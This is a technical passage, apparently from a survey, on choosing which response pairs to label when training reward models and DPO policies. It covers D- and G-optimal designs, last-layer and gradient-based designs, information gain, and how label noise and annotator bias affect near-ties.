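A developer can find out how much a design could save before collecting any labels, because the ratio g_U/d limits the saving under all three criteria. For worst-case error it is the saving itself. For the determinant, the D-efficiency of uniform sampling is at least d/g_U. For average error, tr(V_U⁻¹V(λ)) is a weighted average of the scores zᵀV_U⁻¹z, so it is at most g_U. The trace of a positive definite matrix times the trace of its inverse is at least d², so

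tr(V_U V(λ)⁻¹) ≥ d²/g_U,

and no design can reduce the average error by more than a factor of g_U/d.

| Pool | Features d | Worst-case saving, g_U/d | Best saving on average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs, one unusual | 2 | 50 | 1.67 |
| Das and colleagues, N = 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 1.88 |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | 768 | 768 | 192 |
| Corners of a cube | 768 | 2 | 2 |
| 660,000 Gaussian differences | 768 | 1.26 | At most 1.26 |

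The last row uses independent Gaussian feature differences, so zᵀV_U⁻¹z approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. When d is large, this distribution concentrates around d, and the most extreme of 660,000 pairs is only about 26% above the average. With d = 10, the most extreme pair is about 4.6 times the average. High dimension alone therefore doesn't make a design valuable. The pool must also contain pairs that differ in directions few other pairs cover, and real features probably produce more of these than Gaussian features do.

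A design that accounts for the label weights can also avoid predictable comparisons, which can raise the limit on improvement by a factor of at most 1/(4γ). This maximum is 2.4 when LB = 1 but about 100 when LB = 3. Uniform sampling is therefore a safe choice when g_U/d is close to 1, reward gaps are moderate, and the budget is well above g_U log d, so that random draws cover the pool.

Computing g_U takes two passes over the pool, one to form V_U and one to score every pair using the inverse of V_U. If g_U is large compared with d, the developer should look at the highest-scoring pairs before computing a design. These pairs may be corrupted text, which the developer can delete, or a rare kind of question that users will ask, which needs more labels than uniform sampling would give it.

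## Applying designs to the last layer of a neural reward model

The designs so far need a reward that is linear in known features. Most reward models are deep networks, but their final layer is linear. The reward is θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the vector of activations entering that layer and θ is the layer's weights. The developer can freeze everything below the final layer, run each response in the pool through the network once, subtract the activations of paired responses to get the feature differences z, and compute any of the earlier designs on them. After collecting the labels, the developer retrains the whole network.

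Shen and colleagues call this approach a heuristic and trace it to work on Bayesian last layers and image classification. It takes little computation because the design involves only d weights, even if the network has billions. But it ignores any uncertainty about the lower layers.

### The Laplace approximation and expected information gain

A Bayesian argument leads to the same design. Take the Gaussian prior of variance τ² from the section on D-optimal designs. The Laplace approximation replaces the log-posterior with its second-order expansion around its peak θ̂. The posterior is then Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance A⁻¹, where

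A = I/τ² + Σ σ′(z·θ̂) z zᵀ

and the sum runs over the labelled pairs. The entropy of this Gaussian is a constant minus ½ log det A. Minimising the remaining entropy therefore means maximising det A, which is the D-criterion with a ridge of 1/τ².

Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) scores a pair by how much its label should reduce the posterior entropy. This expected information gain equals the mutual information between the label y and θ, so it can be computed from predictions alone:

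H(y) − E[H(y | θ)].

The first term is the entropy of the label after averaging the predictions over the posterior. The second is the average entropy that remains if θ is known. A pair scores highly when plausible values of θ make confident but conflicting predictions. If every plausible θ predicts a tie, the score is zero.

Under the Gaussian approximation, labelling z changes A to A + w z zᵀ with w = σ′(z·θ̂), and the entropy falls by

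½ log(1 + w zᵀA⁻¹z).

This increases with the greedy determinant score, so the two rules rank pairs identically.

The Gaussian approximation becomes inaccurate while the model is still very uncertain. A binary label carries at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information (a nat is 1.44 bits), but the Gaussian formula has no upper limit. It can exceed 0.69 nats when, for example, the posterior standard deviation of a pair's reward gap is 10.

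| Predicted reward gap | Exact information gain | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

The two labels are almost equally informative, because a gap predicted at 5 could easily be −5. The Gaussian formula evaluates w only at the point estimate, so it gives the first label more than six times as much information as the second. Early in training, a D-optimal design with plug-in weights can therefore leave out pairs whose predicted gaps are large but very uncertain. Once w zᵀA⁻¹z is small, the two columns agree closely.

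### A benchmark of eight selection rules

Shen and colleagues compared last-layer designs with other ways of choosing pairs. Their reward model passes a frozen Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Llama 3 8B embedding of the prompt and response through three hidden layers of 64 units each, so the design has only 64 features.

| Rule | What it looks for in a batch |
|---|---|
| D-opt | Largest determinant of M |
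| Past-aware D-opt | Largest determinant of M with earlier labels included |
| det(XtX) | Largest determinant of V |
| Coreset | A sample whose fitted model is close to the fit on all the data |
| BatchBALD | Largest joint information gain, using a Bayesian network |
| Entropy | Predicted ties |
| Maxdiff | Largest predicted reward gaps |

The paper counts eight rules but defines these seven, and the eighth is presumably random selection. (The next section covers the last two rows.)

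The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, with 40,000 training prompts and ten responses to each. In each round, the D-optimal rules used the gradient shortcut to select 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, and the experimenters then retrained the reward model. The labels came from publicly available "golden" reward models instead of people.

The test set had 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each. One measure was the rank correlation between the learned and golden rewards within each prompt. The other was the golden reward of the response that the learned model ranked first.

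Shen and colleagues report that, over five random seeds, both D-optimal rules beat the others, which had unstable training and much higher variance. The paper shows these results only as learning curves and doesn't give the number of labels saved. It claims no advantage for the past-aware version over the plain one. With 64 features, a batch of 125 labels can cover every direction by itself, which may be why counting earlier labels mattered so little.

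Smaller batches improved both D-optimal rules, but the other rules showed no clear trend. Widening the hidden layers from 64 to 128 units or drawing 1,000 prompts per round instead of 500 changed little.

Weighted selection did worse in the PRISM tests of Liu and colleagues, which had few labels relative to the number of features. Here even the smallest batch had about two labels per feature, so the estimated weights were probably much more reliable. A golden reward model also applies one fixed scoring function, unlike a group of annotators.

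Shen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the reward is already close to linear in the language model's embeddings. The second is that fitting the lower layers by maximum likelihood amounts to choosing a prior for θ from the data (empirical Bayes), which avoids the extra priors that BatchBALD needs. Both are plausible, but the benchmark does not test them.

### Can people compare answers to different prompts?

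The benchmark also allowed pairs of responses to different prompts. In most cases this made every rule more label-efficient, and the entropy rule improved the most. When a model predicts a tie between two responses to the same prompt, they are often near-duplicates with a short z. Tied responses to different prompts usually differ in many ways, so a label on them carries more information.

A reward model can always compare responses to different prompts, because it gives every response a score. A person making such a comparison might have to decide whether a polite refusal to help with a burglary is better than a slightly inaccurate recipe. Shen and colleagues argue that this question has an answer if a single reward function governs all human comparisons, and that changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning should leave responses comparable. They concede that rewards might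 vary so sharply between prompts that labels on one are of little use for learning about another. They did not ask people to make any cross-prompt comparisons.

If the golden model's developers trained it only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, no human judgement determined the part of its reward that depends only on the prompt, yet that part affects every simulated cross-prompt label. The experiment therefore shows that cross-prompt labels help recover a scoring function defined across all prompts, but it does not show whether people have such a function.

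A small pilot could test whether people use a common scale across prompts. If they do, then for a response a to one prompt and responses b and b′ to another, the estimated gap from a to b plus the gap from b to b′ should equal the gap from a to b′. The pilot would also measure how reliable annotators are on cross-prompt questions. If they are half as reliable as on ordinary questions, a near-tie carries a quarter of the information, and z must be twice as long to make up for it.

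### Designs for the last layer of a policy

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the same idea to a log-linear policy trained by DPO, so θ is again the policy's parameter. The first response wins with probability

μ = σ(β(z·θ − b)), where b = log( π₀(y₁|x)/π₀(y₂|x) ),

and one label carries information β²μ(1 − μ) z zᵀ. Apart from the factor β² and the offset b, this is the familiar logistic design. Because of the offset, the most unpredictable labels are those on pairs where the policy favours the first response exactly as strongly as the reference policy does.

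The ADPO algorithm applies the greedy determinant rule with these weights and labels each pair at most once. To save computation, it refits θ̂ only when the number of labels reaches a power of two, and it scores 256 random candidates at a time. A variant, ADPO+, starts with a fully labeled dataset, estimates θ from the labels, and selects a subset for training, which reduces training time but not the number of labels needed.

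With high probability, the largest logit error in the pool, max β|z·(θ̂ − θ*)|, is at most of order d/√n, ignoring logarithms. This is the same rate as for APO and ODPO. Because the algorithm can't label a pair twice, the theorem also assumes that at every step the best remaining pair scores at least 1/κ times as much as any pair in the pool, including those already labelled. The constant κ multiplies the bound on the squared error.

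Suppose ADPO has labelled 50 pairs from the 100-pair pool once each, the one unusual pair and 49 common ones, with equal weights and a tiny ridge. The unusual pair would still score about 1 if it were available, but the remaining common pairs score about 1/49. κ must therefore be at least 49, and it grows linearly with n, so the bound never shrinks. This is the right behaviour here, because the estimate for the unusual pair depends on a single label. Kveton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no upper limit on κ.

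Their simulations turn the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into preference problems with 384 features, 65,536 pairs and logistic labels. On CIFAR-10, ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 pairs to match the maximum logit error of uniform sampling with 32,768 pairs, and fewer than 16,384 to match that of APO with 32,768. But ADPO+ chose its pairs using all 65,536 labels. ADPO, which chooses pairs before seeing the labels, was never worse than the baselines on maximum logit error and beat them on every measure at larger budgets. Since APO leaves out the label weights, this is some evidence that the weights help when the model is correct and labels are plentiful.

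The language-model tests used Llama-3.2 (3B) and Phi-3, with 4,096 last-layer features and 5,000 pairs from Nectar. ADPO+ had the best likelihood and margin, and ADPO was among the best three of the five methods at larger budgets. Accuracy showed no clear pattern, which Kveton and colleagues attribute to the many pairs whose responses were similar in quality.

The test could hardly have distinguished between the methods, because at a budget of 4,096 labels, any two selections from the 5,000 pairs share at least 3,192 pairs. The measures also average over the same 5,000 pairs, so most of the evaluation data was also training data.

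A language model isn't log-linear in its last-layer features either. The log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, each with its own normalising term. These terms don't cancel when two responses are compared, whereas the single normaliser of a log-linear policy does. The theorem therefore describes an approximation to DPO on a language model, even if the features stay fixed.

### When retraining changes the features

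Not every change that retraining makes to φ harms a design. An invertible linear change, for example, leaves the D-criterion's ranking of designs intact.

The harmful changes are those that introduce new distinctions. Suppose the early features record an answer's length and tone but not whether it is correct. A correct and an incorrect answer of the same length and tone then have z close to zero, so the design assigns the pair no labels, and the network never gets the data it needs to learn to represent correctness. Uniform sampling would label such pairs in proportion to their number, so it is worth reserving part of the budget for it.

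A feature that the network represents only weakly can also get too few labels. Suppose one kind of pair has feature difference z = (1, 0), another has z = (0, 0.01), and the ridge is 1. After k labels on the first kind, another such pair scores 1/(1 + k) under the unweighted greedy rule. The second kind scores 0.0001, so it gets no labels until the first kind has had about 10,000. If both differences had length 1, the rule would alternate between them.

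The ridge term causes the design to neglect features with small values, since without it the D-criterion does not depend on the features' units. This neglect is sensible if the prior is right and features this small can hardly affect the reward, but it is a mistake if retraining would have amplified them.

Old labels remain useful after retraining. The developer can recompute z for the labelled pairs, form the new V, and find the highest score g in the pool. The existing labels then have a D-efficiency of at least d/g for the new features, and the highest-scoring pairs are the ones to label next.

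### When the reward is not linear in the features

Even if φ never changes, the reward may not be linear in it. Suppose there is one feature. In 99% of pairs, the feature difference z is 1 and the true reward gap is 1. In the rest, z is 3 and the true gap is 1.5. A D-optimal design, weighted or not, puts every label on the rare pairs. Its estimate converges to θ = 0.5, which gives the better response in a common pair a 62% chance of winning when the true probability is 73%. More labels reduce the variance of the estimate but don't correct this error. Uniform sampling gives an estimate of about 0.98, which is nearly right for the common pairs but far too high for the rare ones.

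An analysis of this kind of error appears in Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. Language models supply most of the labels in their setting, so the design must separate a judge's bias from the human reward. The developer first learns features that describe the bias from m earlier observations, then chooses n new labels. The expected loss of the resulting policy is approximately

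Φ/n + C/m.

Φ depends on how informative the design is, and C depends on how strongly errors in the learned features affect it. New labels reduce only the first term. In one simulated example, the second term doubles the loss when m = n/4 and adds 25% when m = n.

Because both constants depend on the design, errors in the features can change which design is best. In a simulation with n = 960, the design that is better for perfectly known bias features performed worse than a simpler one when m was small, matched it at around m = n, and outperformed it at m = 2n. Du and colleagues held the features of the human reward fixed, so the simulation is direct evidence only about the bias features. However, their formula for the shift in θ̂ starts from an error in the log-odds, and errors from poor reward features would enter the same way.

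D-optimal selection was also tested on 49,635 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The method compresses frozen embeddings from a Qwen3 model to two reward features. The results are averages over 17 judges, 15 budgets and 15 random splits.

| Selection rule | Policy regret (× 10⁻³) | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
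| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Past-aware D-optimal | 2.46 | 58.19% |
| Adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

D-optimal selection halved the regret but did not improve predictions of people's choices. The regret compares each policy with a reward fitted to other human labels, so it can fall without the model getting better at predicting what people choose. The method that Du and colleagues propose, shown in the last row, is only 0.05 percentage points more accurate than random selection.

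### Remedies for changing or incomplete features

The simplest remedy is to recompute the features after each batch. Shen and colleagues got better results with small batches, which is consistent with this advice. But each retraining also updated θ̂ and hence the label weights, so their experiment can't separate the effect of that update from the effect of the new features.

Another remedy is to replace φ with the gradient of the reward with respect to weights in every layer. This extends the linear case, where the gradient with respect to θ is φ itself. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient of DPO's implicit reward with respect to LoRA weights, which are small trainable matrices added to a model's frozen ones. It randomly projects these gradients to 8,192 dimensions and greedily picks the pairs with the largest zᵀV⁻¹z, where z is now a difference of gradients. After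 each batch of 50 labels, it retrains the model, generates new responses and recomputes the gradients.

The supporting theorem covers fully connected networks above a certain width. The gradients of very wide networks barely change during training, so the theorem largely avoids the problem of changing features.

In tests with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarisation and long-form question answering, ActiveDPO earned higher average rewards than random selection, APO and a heuristic based on reward gaps. Performance fell with projections below 8,192 dimensions and did not improve above that. The comparison is weakened by the use of a reward model both to supply the labels and to score the results. ActiveDPO also generated new responses while APO kept the original ones, so its advantage over APO may come partly from the new responses.

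Lin and colleagues also show that the best data depend on the model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two disjoint sets of examples and then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the highest win rate for one version and the lowest for the other. This result supports recomputing a design as the model changes, although the datasets were clusters of similar examples rather than designs.

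Normalisation stops pairs from looking extreme only because their gradients are long. ActiveDPO scales every gradient to length 1 before selection, which consistently helped on question answering with Gemma-2B but made only a marginal difference on summarisation. The paper gives conflicting reasons, stating in one place that longer responses have smaller gradients and in another that they have larger ones. If the linear model is right, normalisation also discards useful information, because a longer z is more informative.

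A developer can avoid relying on one set of features by training an ensemble of reward models and selecting response pairs on which they disagree. Two responses with identical features in one network may have different features in another, so the ensemble can detect uncertainty that a last-layer design misses. However, training several large networks takes more compute than training one.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) reduce this computation. They train one network on a small warm-up set, find the main directions in which its weights moved, and let the weights vary only along those directions. After each label, they update the distribution over the weights with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a Gaussian estimate as data arrive. They then sample many networks from this distribution, which takes little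 computation, and calculate the BALD score from the networks' predictions. On simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat four other Bayesian methods in label efficiency and calibration and ran much faster. But the directions stay fixed after the warm-up, so they can become outdated, as last-layer features can.

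## Uncertainty-driven selection and the reliability of labels on near-ties

The greedy D-optimal score multiplies how unpredictable a pair's label is by how uncertain its reward gap still is. Simpler selection rules use only one quantity per pair.

- Entropy sampling picks the pair whose predicted win probability is closest to 0.5, which is the pair with the smallest |z·θ̂|.
- Largest-margin selection does the opposite and picks the pair with the largest |z·θ̂|. Shen and colleagues explain its appeal by the purpose of a reward model, which is to find responses with high rewards.
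- Selection by parameter uncertainty picks the pair with the largest zᵀM⁻¹z, as APO does, and ignores how predictable the label is.

Entropy sampling and largest-margin selection both did worse than D-optimal selection in the benchmark of Shen and colleagues.

### Uncertainty that labels can reduce

A predicted win probability of 0.5 can come from a poorly measured reward gap or from a near-tie. Suppose the estimated gap is 0 for two pairs, with a standard error of 3 for one and 0.3 for the other. Entropy sampling rates them equally, but the expected information gain, the BALD score from the previous section, is 0.33 nats for the uncertain pair and 0.011 nats for the well-measured one. For the well-measured pair, nearly all the uncertainty about the label comes from randomness in the annotator's answer, which more labels would not reduce.

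Near-duplicates are an extreme case. Entropy sampling ranks them at the top even though, unlike near-ties with a long z, they reveal almost nothing.

A predicted tie may also not be a true tie. If the predicted gap is zero with a standard error of 3, the true gap has a 74% probability of exceeding 1 in either direction, so an annotator will probably find the question fairly easy. With a standard error of 0.3, that probability is below 0.1%. Predicted ties therefore tend to be easy questions early in a project and hard ones later, once the estimates are good.

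### Getting every preference the right way round

Zhao and Jun argue that G- and D-optimal designs optimize the wrong objective. These designs narrow confidence intervals wherever they are wide, but a reward model ranks two responses correctly as soon as the estimated gap between their rewards has the right sign. If the interval for a gap runs from 1 to 5, narrowing it can't change the ranking. Labels are more useful for an interval that contains zero, even if it is much narrower.

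Their goal is to get the sign of every gap in the pool right with probability at least 1 − δ. A sign is right if the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the gap itself. By the confidence interval they use, that error is at most a constant times √(zᵀM⁻¹z/n), ignoring logarithms. The number of labels needed is therefore proportional to the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z/(z·θ*)², and the best design achieves

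ρ* = min over λ of max over z of zᵀM(λ, θ*)⁻¹z / (z·θ*)².

This is G-optimality with each pair's variance divided by its squared reward gap. A pair with a gap of 0.1 counts 100 times as much as a pair with the same variance and a gap of 1.

Since θ* is unknown, their main algorithm works in rounds.

1. Label pairs from a G-optimal design and fit a first θ̂.
2. Compute a design that estimates the gaps of all undecided pairs to within ε, and collect the labels.
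3. Drop every pair with |z·θ̂| > ε, halve ε and return to step 2, until no undecided pairs remain.
4. Label all the pairs from step 2 again, and fit the final model to the new labels only.

Step 4 is necessary because the confidence interval holds only for pairs chosen independently of the labels. It doubles the cost of the main rounds.

The constants make this version impractical. For 15 features, 100 pairs, gaps of up to 1 and δ = 0.05, step 1 alone needs about 6.5 million labels. The design in step 2 must also keep the variance low over the whole pool, or the interval isn't valid. With 15 features, this requirement determines the design until ε falls below about 0.05, a gap at which the better response wins 51% of the time. Until then, the algorithm uses a G-optimal design with label weights and doesn't focus on near-ties.

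### The greedy rule

Zhao and Jun also propose a much simpler rule. Let D(z) be the half-width of the confidence interval for a pair's gap. The rule labels the pair with the largest

D(z) − |z·θ̂|,

which they call the remaining uncertainty. It is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it no longer contains zero. In this example, each of the four rules picks a different pair.

| Estimated gap | Half-width D | Remaining uncertainty | Rule that picks this pair |
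|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | Largest margin |
| 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 | Parameter uncertainty |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.08 | Entropy |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Zhao and Jun |

The third row is a near-duplicate. Its interval is narrow because z is short, so the greedy rule passes over it.

Zhao and Jun show the greedy rule's advantage on a pool of d pairs with feature differences e₁, …, e_d. The true gap is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small ε. Each label is informative about only one pair, and determining the sign of a gap u takes a number of labels proportional to 1/(σ′(u)u²). The greedy rule stops labelling a pair once the sign of its gap is clear, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. APO keeps all the variances about equal, so it estimates every gap as precisely as the smallest one requires and needs on the order of d/ε² labels.

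With d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give about 173,000 labels for the greedy rule and 9.7 million for APO, a 56-fold difference. (The proof applies the fixed-design interval to adaptively chosen pairs. That costs little here because the pairs don't share any features, but the paper has no guarantee for the greedy rule on general pools.)

### The lower bound

To reverse the sign of a pair with gap g, θ* must change by some vector v with z·v = −g. The smallest such change, measured by vᵀMv, is g²/(zᵀM⁻¹z). If this is tiny, the two parameters predict almost the same labels, and only a large sample can tell them apart. From this, Zhao and Jun prove that any method that reaches their goal for every θ* without exact ties needs on average at least

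8σ′(B) · ρ* · log(1/(2.4δ))

labels, where B is the largest reward gap in the pool. In the 100-pair example this is about 3,000 labels. The factor 8σ′(B) is 1.6 for B = 1 but only 0.08 when the most lopsided pair is 99-to-1, so the bound is weaker for pools with very predictable comparisons. It matches only the part of the main algorithm's cost that depends on ρ*, and not the expensive first step.

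### Experiments with the greedy rule and the design

The accuracy test used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset with frozen features from Gemma 2 (2B) and batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences better than random selection, entropy sampling, APO, D-optimal selection and a rule for streaming data. D-optimal selection did well early and then levelled off, while entropy sampling started slowly and nearly caught up with the greedy rule. Zhao and Jun say D-optimal selection levelled off because it does not use the labels, but the formula they give for it includes the label weights at θ̂, which depend on the labels.

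Another test used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 1,000 prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. The greedy rule beat all five baselines at three budgets. Its gains over D-optimal selection were smaller, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

The dataset has one fixed label per pair, so these tests can't show what happens when annotators answer near-ties inconsistently. Annotators agree about 63% of the time on this kind of data, a figure that *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites from earlier work. If two annotators choose independently and are equally likely to pick the favored response, 63% agreement corresponds to each picking it with a probability of about 76%.

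The synthetic test covered a practical version of the round-based algorithm, which replaces the huge first step with 75 labels. Of the test's 100 pairs, 60 have clear gaps. The other 40 have short feature differences and gaps between 0.045 and 0.09, so the better response wins about 51 to 52% of the time. The algorithm separated more gaps from zero than any baseline at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Entropy sampling did far worse than the rest because it used its labels on the 40 hard pairs. The feature differences of these pairs all share one direction apart from their θ* component, so the labels gave little information about the other 60. The score counts pairs whose estimated gap exceeds its estimated uncertainty, regardless of whether the gap's sign is correct.

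### Is the sign of a tiny gap worth its labels?

A label is much less useful on a near-tie than on a clear pair. If a developer labels only one pair and its reward gap is 0.1, it takes about 1,100 labels to get the sign of the gap right 95% of the time. With a gap of 1, it takes 14. Choosing the wrong response also loses only 0.1 in reward in the near-tie, compared with 1 in the clear pair. Per label, settling the clear pair therefore saves almost 800 times as much expected reward.

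Getting every sign right is infeasible in a large pool. If the gaps of the 660,000 pairs from the first section follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the smallest gap is typically about 2 × 10⁻⁶. That pair would need about a trillion labels before the standard error was as small as the gap. If the pool contains an exact tie, ρ* is infinite.

Zhao and Jun want to order all the responses, which is a fair reason to care about moderate gaps, but a wrong order hardly matters when two responses are almost equally good. Adding a tolerance τ solves this problem. Each variance is divided by the larger of (z·θ*)² and τ², so the design allocates no extra queries to a pair once its gap is known to within τ. With a large τ this becomes G-optimality, and with τ = 0 it is the original criterion.

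### Labels that flip at a constant rate

A common objection to labelling near-ties is that people answer them unreliably. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for some of this unreliability, since it gives each option in an exact tie a probability of one half. The objection must therefore concern errors beyond those the model predicts.

Suppose every label flips with rate f, whatever the pair, because annotators misread questions or click the wrong button. The observed win probability for a gap u is then p = f + (1 − 2f)σ(u), and one label's information about the gap is

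(1 − 2f)² σ′(u)² / [p(1 − p)].

| Reward gap u | Information without flips | Information with f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.115 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

Constant label noise is a reason to prefer closer pairs. A tie is 2.4 times as informative as a gap of 2 without flips, and 3.6 times as informative when 10% of labels are flipped. Flips remove a larger share of the information from clear pairs because a label favoring the worse response is more likely to be a mistake there than in a close pair. They also reduce the best one-dimensional difference from 2.40 to about 1.8. Before flips, the better response wins 92% of the time at the first difference and 86% at the second.

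### Errors that are worst near zero

The objection does hold if unreliability is concentrated on near-ties. Suppose annotators can't perceive gaps below some threshold and answer those queries at random. Within this indifference zone, the win probability is 0.5 for every gap, so a label carries no information about the gap's size or sign. Zhao and Jun's criterion would allocate the most labels to these pairs. As the dispute over utility balance showed, even a modest drop in reliability on ties is enough to cancel the advantage of querying them.

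A developer can learn which option in a near-tie has the higher reward without labeling that pair. Let θ* = (1, 0.9), and let the target pair have feature difference z = (1, −1), so its reward gap is 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, splitting the labels between pairs with z = (1, 0) and z = (0, 1) estimates this gap as precisely as labeling the target pair directly, but takes five times as many labels. If labelers cannot perceive gaps below 0.3, direct labels are useless, but the indirect ones still work as long as the reward is linear.

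Annotator bias is more harmful than indifference because additional labels can increase confidence in the wrong order. Suppose annotators favour longer responses, so that the longer response in a pair wins with probability σ(u + b), where u is its true advantage over the shorter one. If b = 0.3, the estimated order is wrong for every pair in which the shorter response is better by less than 0.3.

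Broukhim and colleagues found two biases of this kind in their participants' ratings, one towards longer responses and one towards whichever response came second. A developer can randomise the order, which brings the win rate of an exact tie back to 0.5, but this doesn't remove the length bias because the longer response is longer in either position. A developer also can't tell from the labels alone whether annotators value the extra content or are merely impressed by its length.

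### What human annotators do

In several recent datasets, agreement falls as responses get closer in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers that a language model had written with and without access to their personal information. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same response again in 58.6% of the pairs where they had first called it "slightly better" (17 of 29) and 73.9% of those where they had called it "much better" (34 of 46). The difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

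Broukhim and colleagues collected about nine ratings of each response to 100 prompts. They sorted the prompts by how far apart an AI model rated the two responses. A single human rating matched the whole panel's winner on 76–78% of prompts with the widest gaps and on 49–52% of those with the narrowest. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports that experts seldom agreed when they compared systems of similar quality, and agreed much more often on three clearly different systems.

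The Bradley–Terry model already predicts less agreement on closer pairs, so these results don't show that near-tie labels are less reliable than the model predicts. If two sessions are independent draws with the same win probability, the repeat rates in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correspond to win probabilities of 71% and 85%. The label weights are then 0.21 and 0.13, so for the same z, a "slightly better" pair would still be more informative. On the narrowest prompts of Broukhim and colleagues, the panel's winner is uncertain, which would lower the match rate even if every rater followed the model.

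Studies that allow ties give better evidence for an indifference zone. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, text raters scored the two responses a median of 34 points out of 100 apart when they declared a winner, and an average of 3.3 points apart when they declared a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where annotators compared research ideas, two people picked opposite winners in 10% of cases and gave the same answer in 44%. In the other 46%, one person saw a difference and the other did not. Neither study shows what these people would have answered if ties had been forbidden, so the coin-toss part of the hypothesis remains untested.

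Annotators can also disagree for reasons other than noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) traced most disagreements between annotators to causes such as underspecified tasks and differences in taste about response style. When a pair splits annotators evenly, two groups may therefore hold firm, opposite views on it. Entropy sampling can't distinguish this case from a tie, but asking the same people twice can, because people with firm views repeat their answers.

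Language model annotators have similar problems. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two GPT models changed about 14% of their verdicts when asked the same question again. Their verdicts never changed on many questions but were nearly random on others, so a single flip rate would describe these judges poorly.

### Asking questions that people can answer

An earlier robotics paper, *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), illustrates this problem with a household robot learning how fast its user wants it to move. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the user's favourite, the question that splits the possibilities in half is whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, which no user could answer reliably.

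Volume removal is a popular rule that picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate values of θ. For a question with K options, the score is 1 minus the sum of the squared answer probabilities, averaged over θ. This score can't exceed 1 − 1/K, and a question with K identical options reaches that maximum even though its answer teaches the robot nothing. In practice, the rule worked only because the optimisation usually got stuck on some other question.

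Bıyık and colleagues instead use expected information gain (the BALD score), which they interpret as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own. The rule therefore favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person finds obvious. The method also stops asking when no question's expected information gain outweighs the burden of asking it, such as the user's time.

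In four simulated tasks, questions chosen by information gain led to faster reward learning than those chosen by volume removal and received fewer wrong answers, especially early on. The user study had 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had chosen them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported fewer indistinguishable options and preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the information-gain questions.

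This is good evidence that a selection rule can make questions easier without slowing learning. But participants saw questions from only one alternative rule, which favors identical options. Weighted D-optimal selection also avoids that flaw, because identical responses have z = 0 and a score of zero. Information gain also relies on the assumed model of human choice. If people are less reliable on near-ties than the model predicts, information gain will overrate those questions too.

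### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to let annotators declare a tie. In the model of Bıyık and colleagues, an annotator picks the first response with probability σ(u − δ), picks the second with probability σ(−u − δ), and otherwise answers "about equal". (Here δ is the smallest difference that people notice, not a failure probability.) If δ = 1 and the model is right, the extra option raises the information from an exact tie by 15%, from 0.25 to 0.29. At a gap of 2, the information rises by 90%, from 0.105 to 0.199, because a clear verdict is now evidence against a near-tie. An exact tie is then 1.4 times as informative as a gap of 2, down from 2.4 times.

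The drawback of a tie option is that people use it differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. A developer would have to estimate δ for each annotator. Graded answers have the same problem. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of 40,476 comparisons, used annotators from two companies. Those from one company chose "slightly better" more often, possibly because the companies trained their staff differently.

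Having several people label the same pair reduces noise, but the labeling effort grows in proportion to the number of raters. Broukhim and colleagues estimate that moderate reliability takes three to four raters and good reliability about nine. The developer should keep the individual answers, since a majority vote of three on a near-tie retains only 75% of the information in the separate labels, and a vote of nine only 67%. Repetition can also reveal an indifference zone, inside which further repetition is wasted. Distinguishing a coin toss from a true gap of 0.5 by two standard errors takes about 67 labels, so it is better to look for the zone by pooling answers from many pairs with similar predicted gaps.

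A robust likelihood replaces σ(u) by f + (1 − 2f)σ(u) when fitting θ. With f = 0.1, a label that contradicts a predicted gap of 4 contributes a gradient only an eighth as large as in ordinary logistic regression. But the log-likelihood is no longer concave, so the fit can end in a local optimum, and f is hard to separate from the norm of θ. The correction may not be worth making if only the order of responses matters. Ordinary logistic regression on a single pair with a gap of 2 and 10% flips converges to a gap of 1.4, which has the right sign. A robust likelihood also does not correct length bias.

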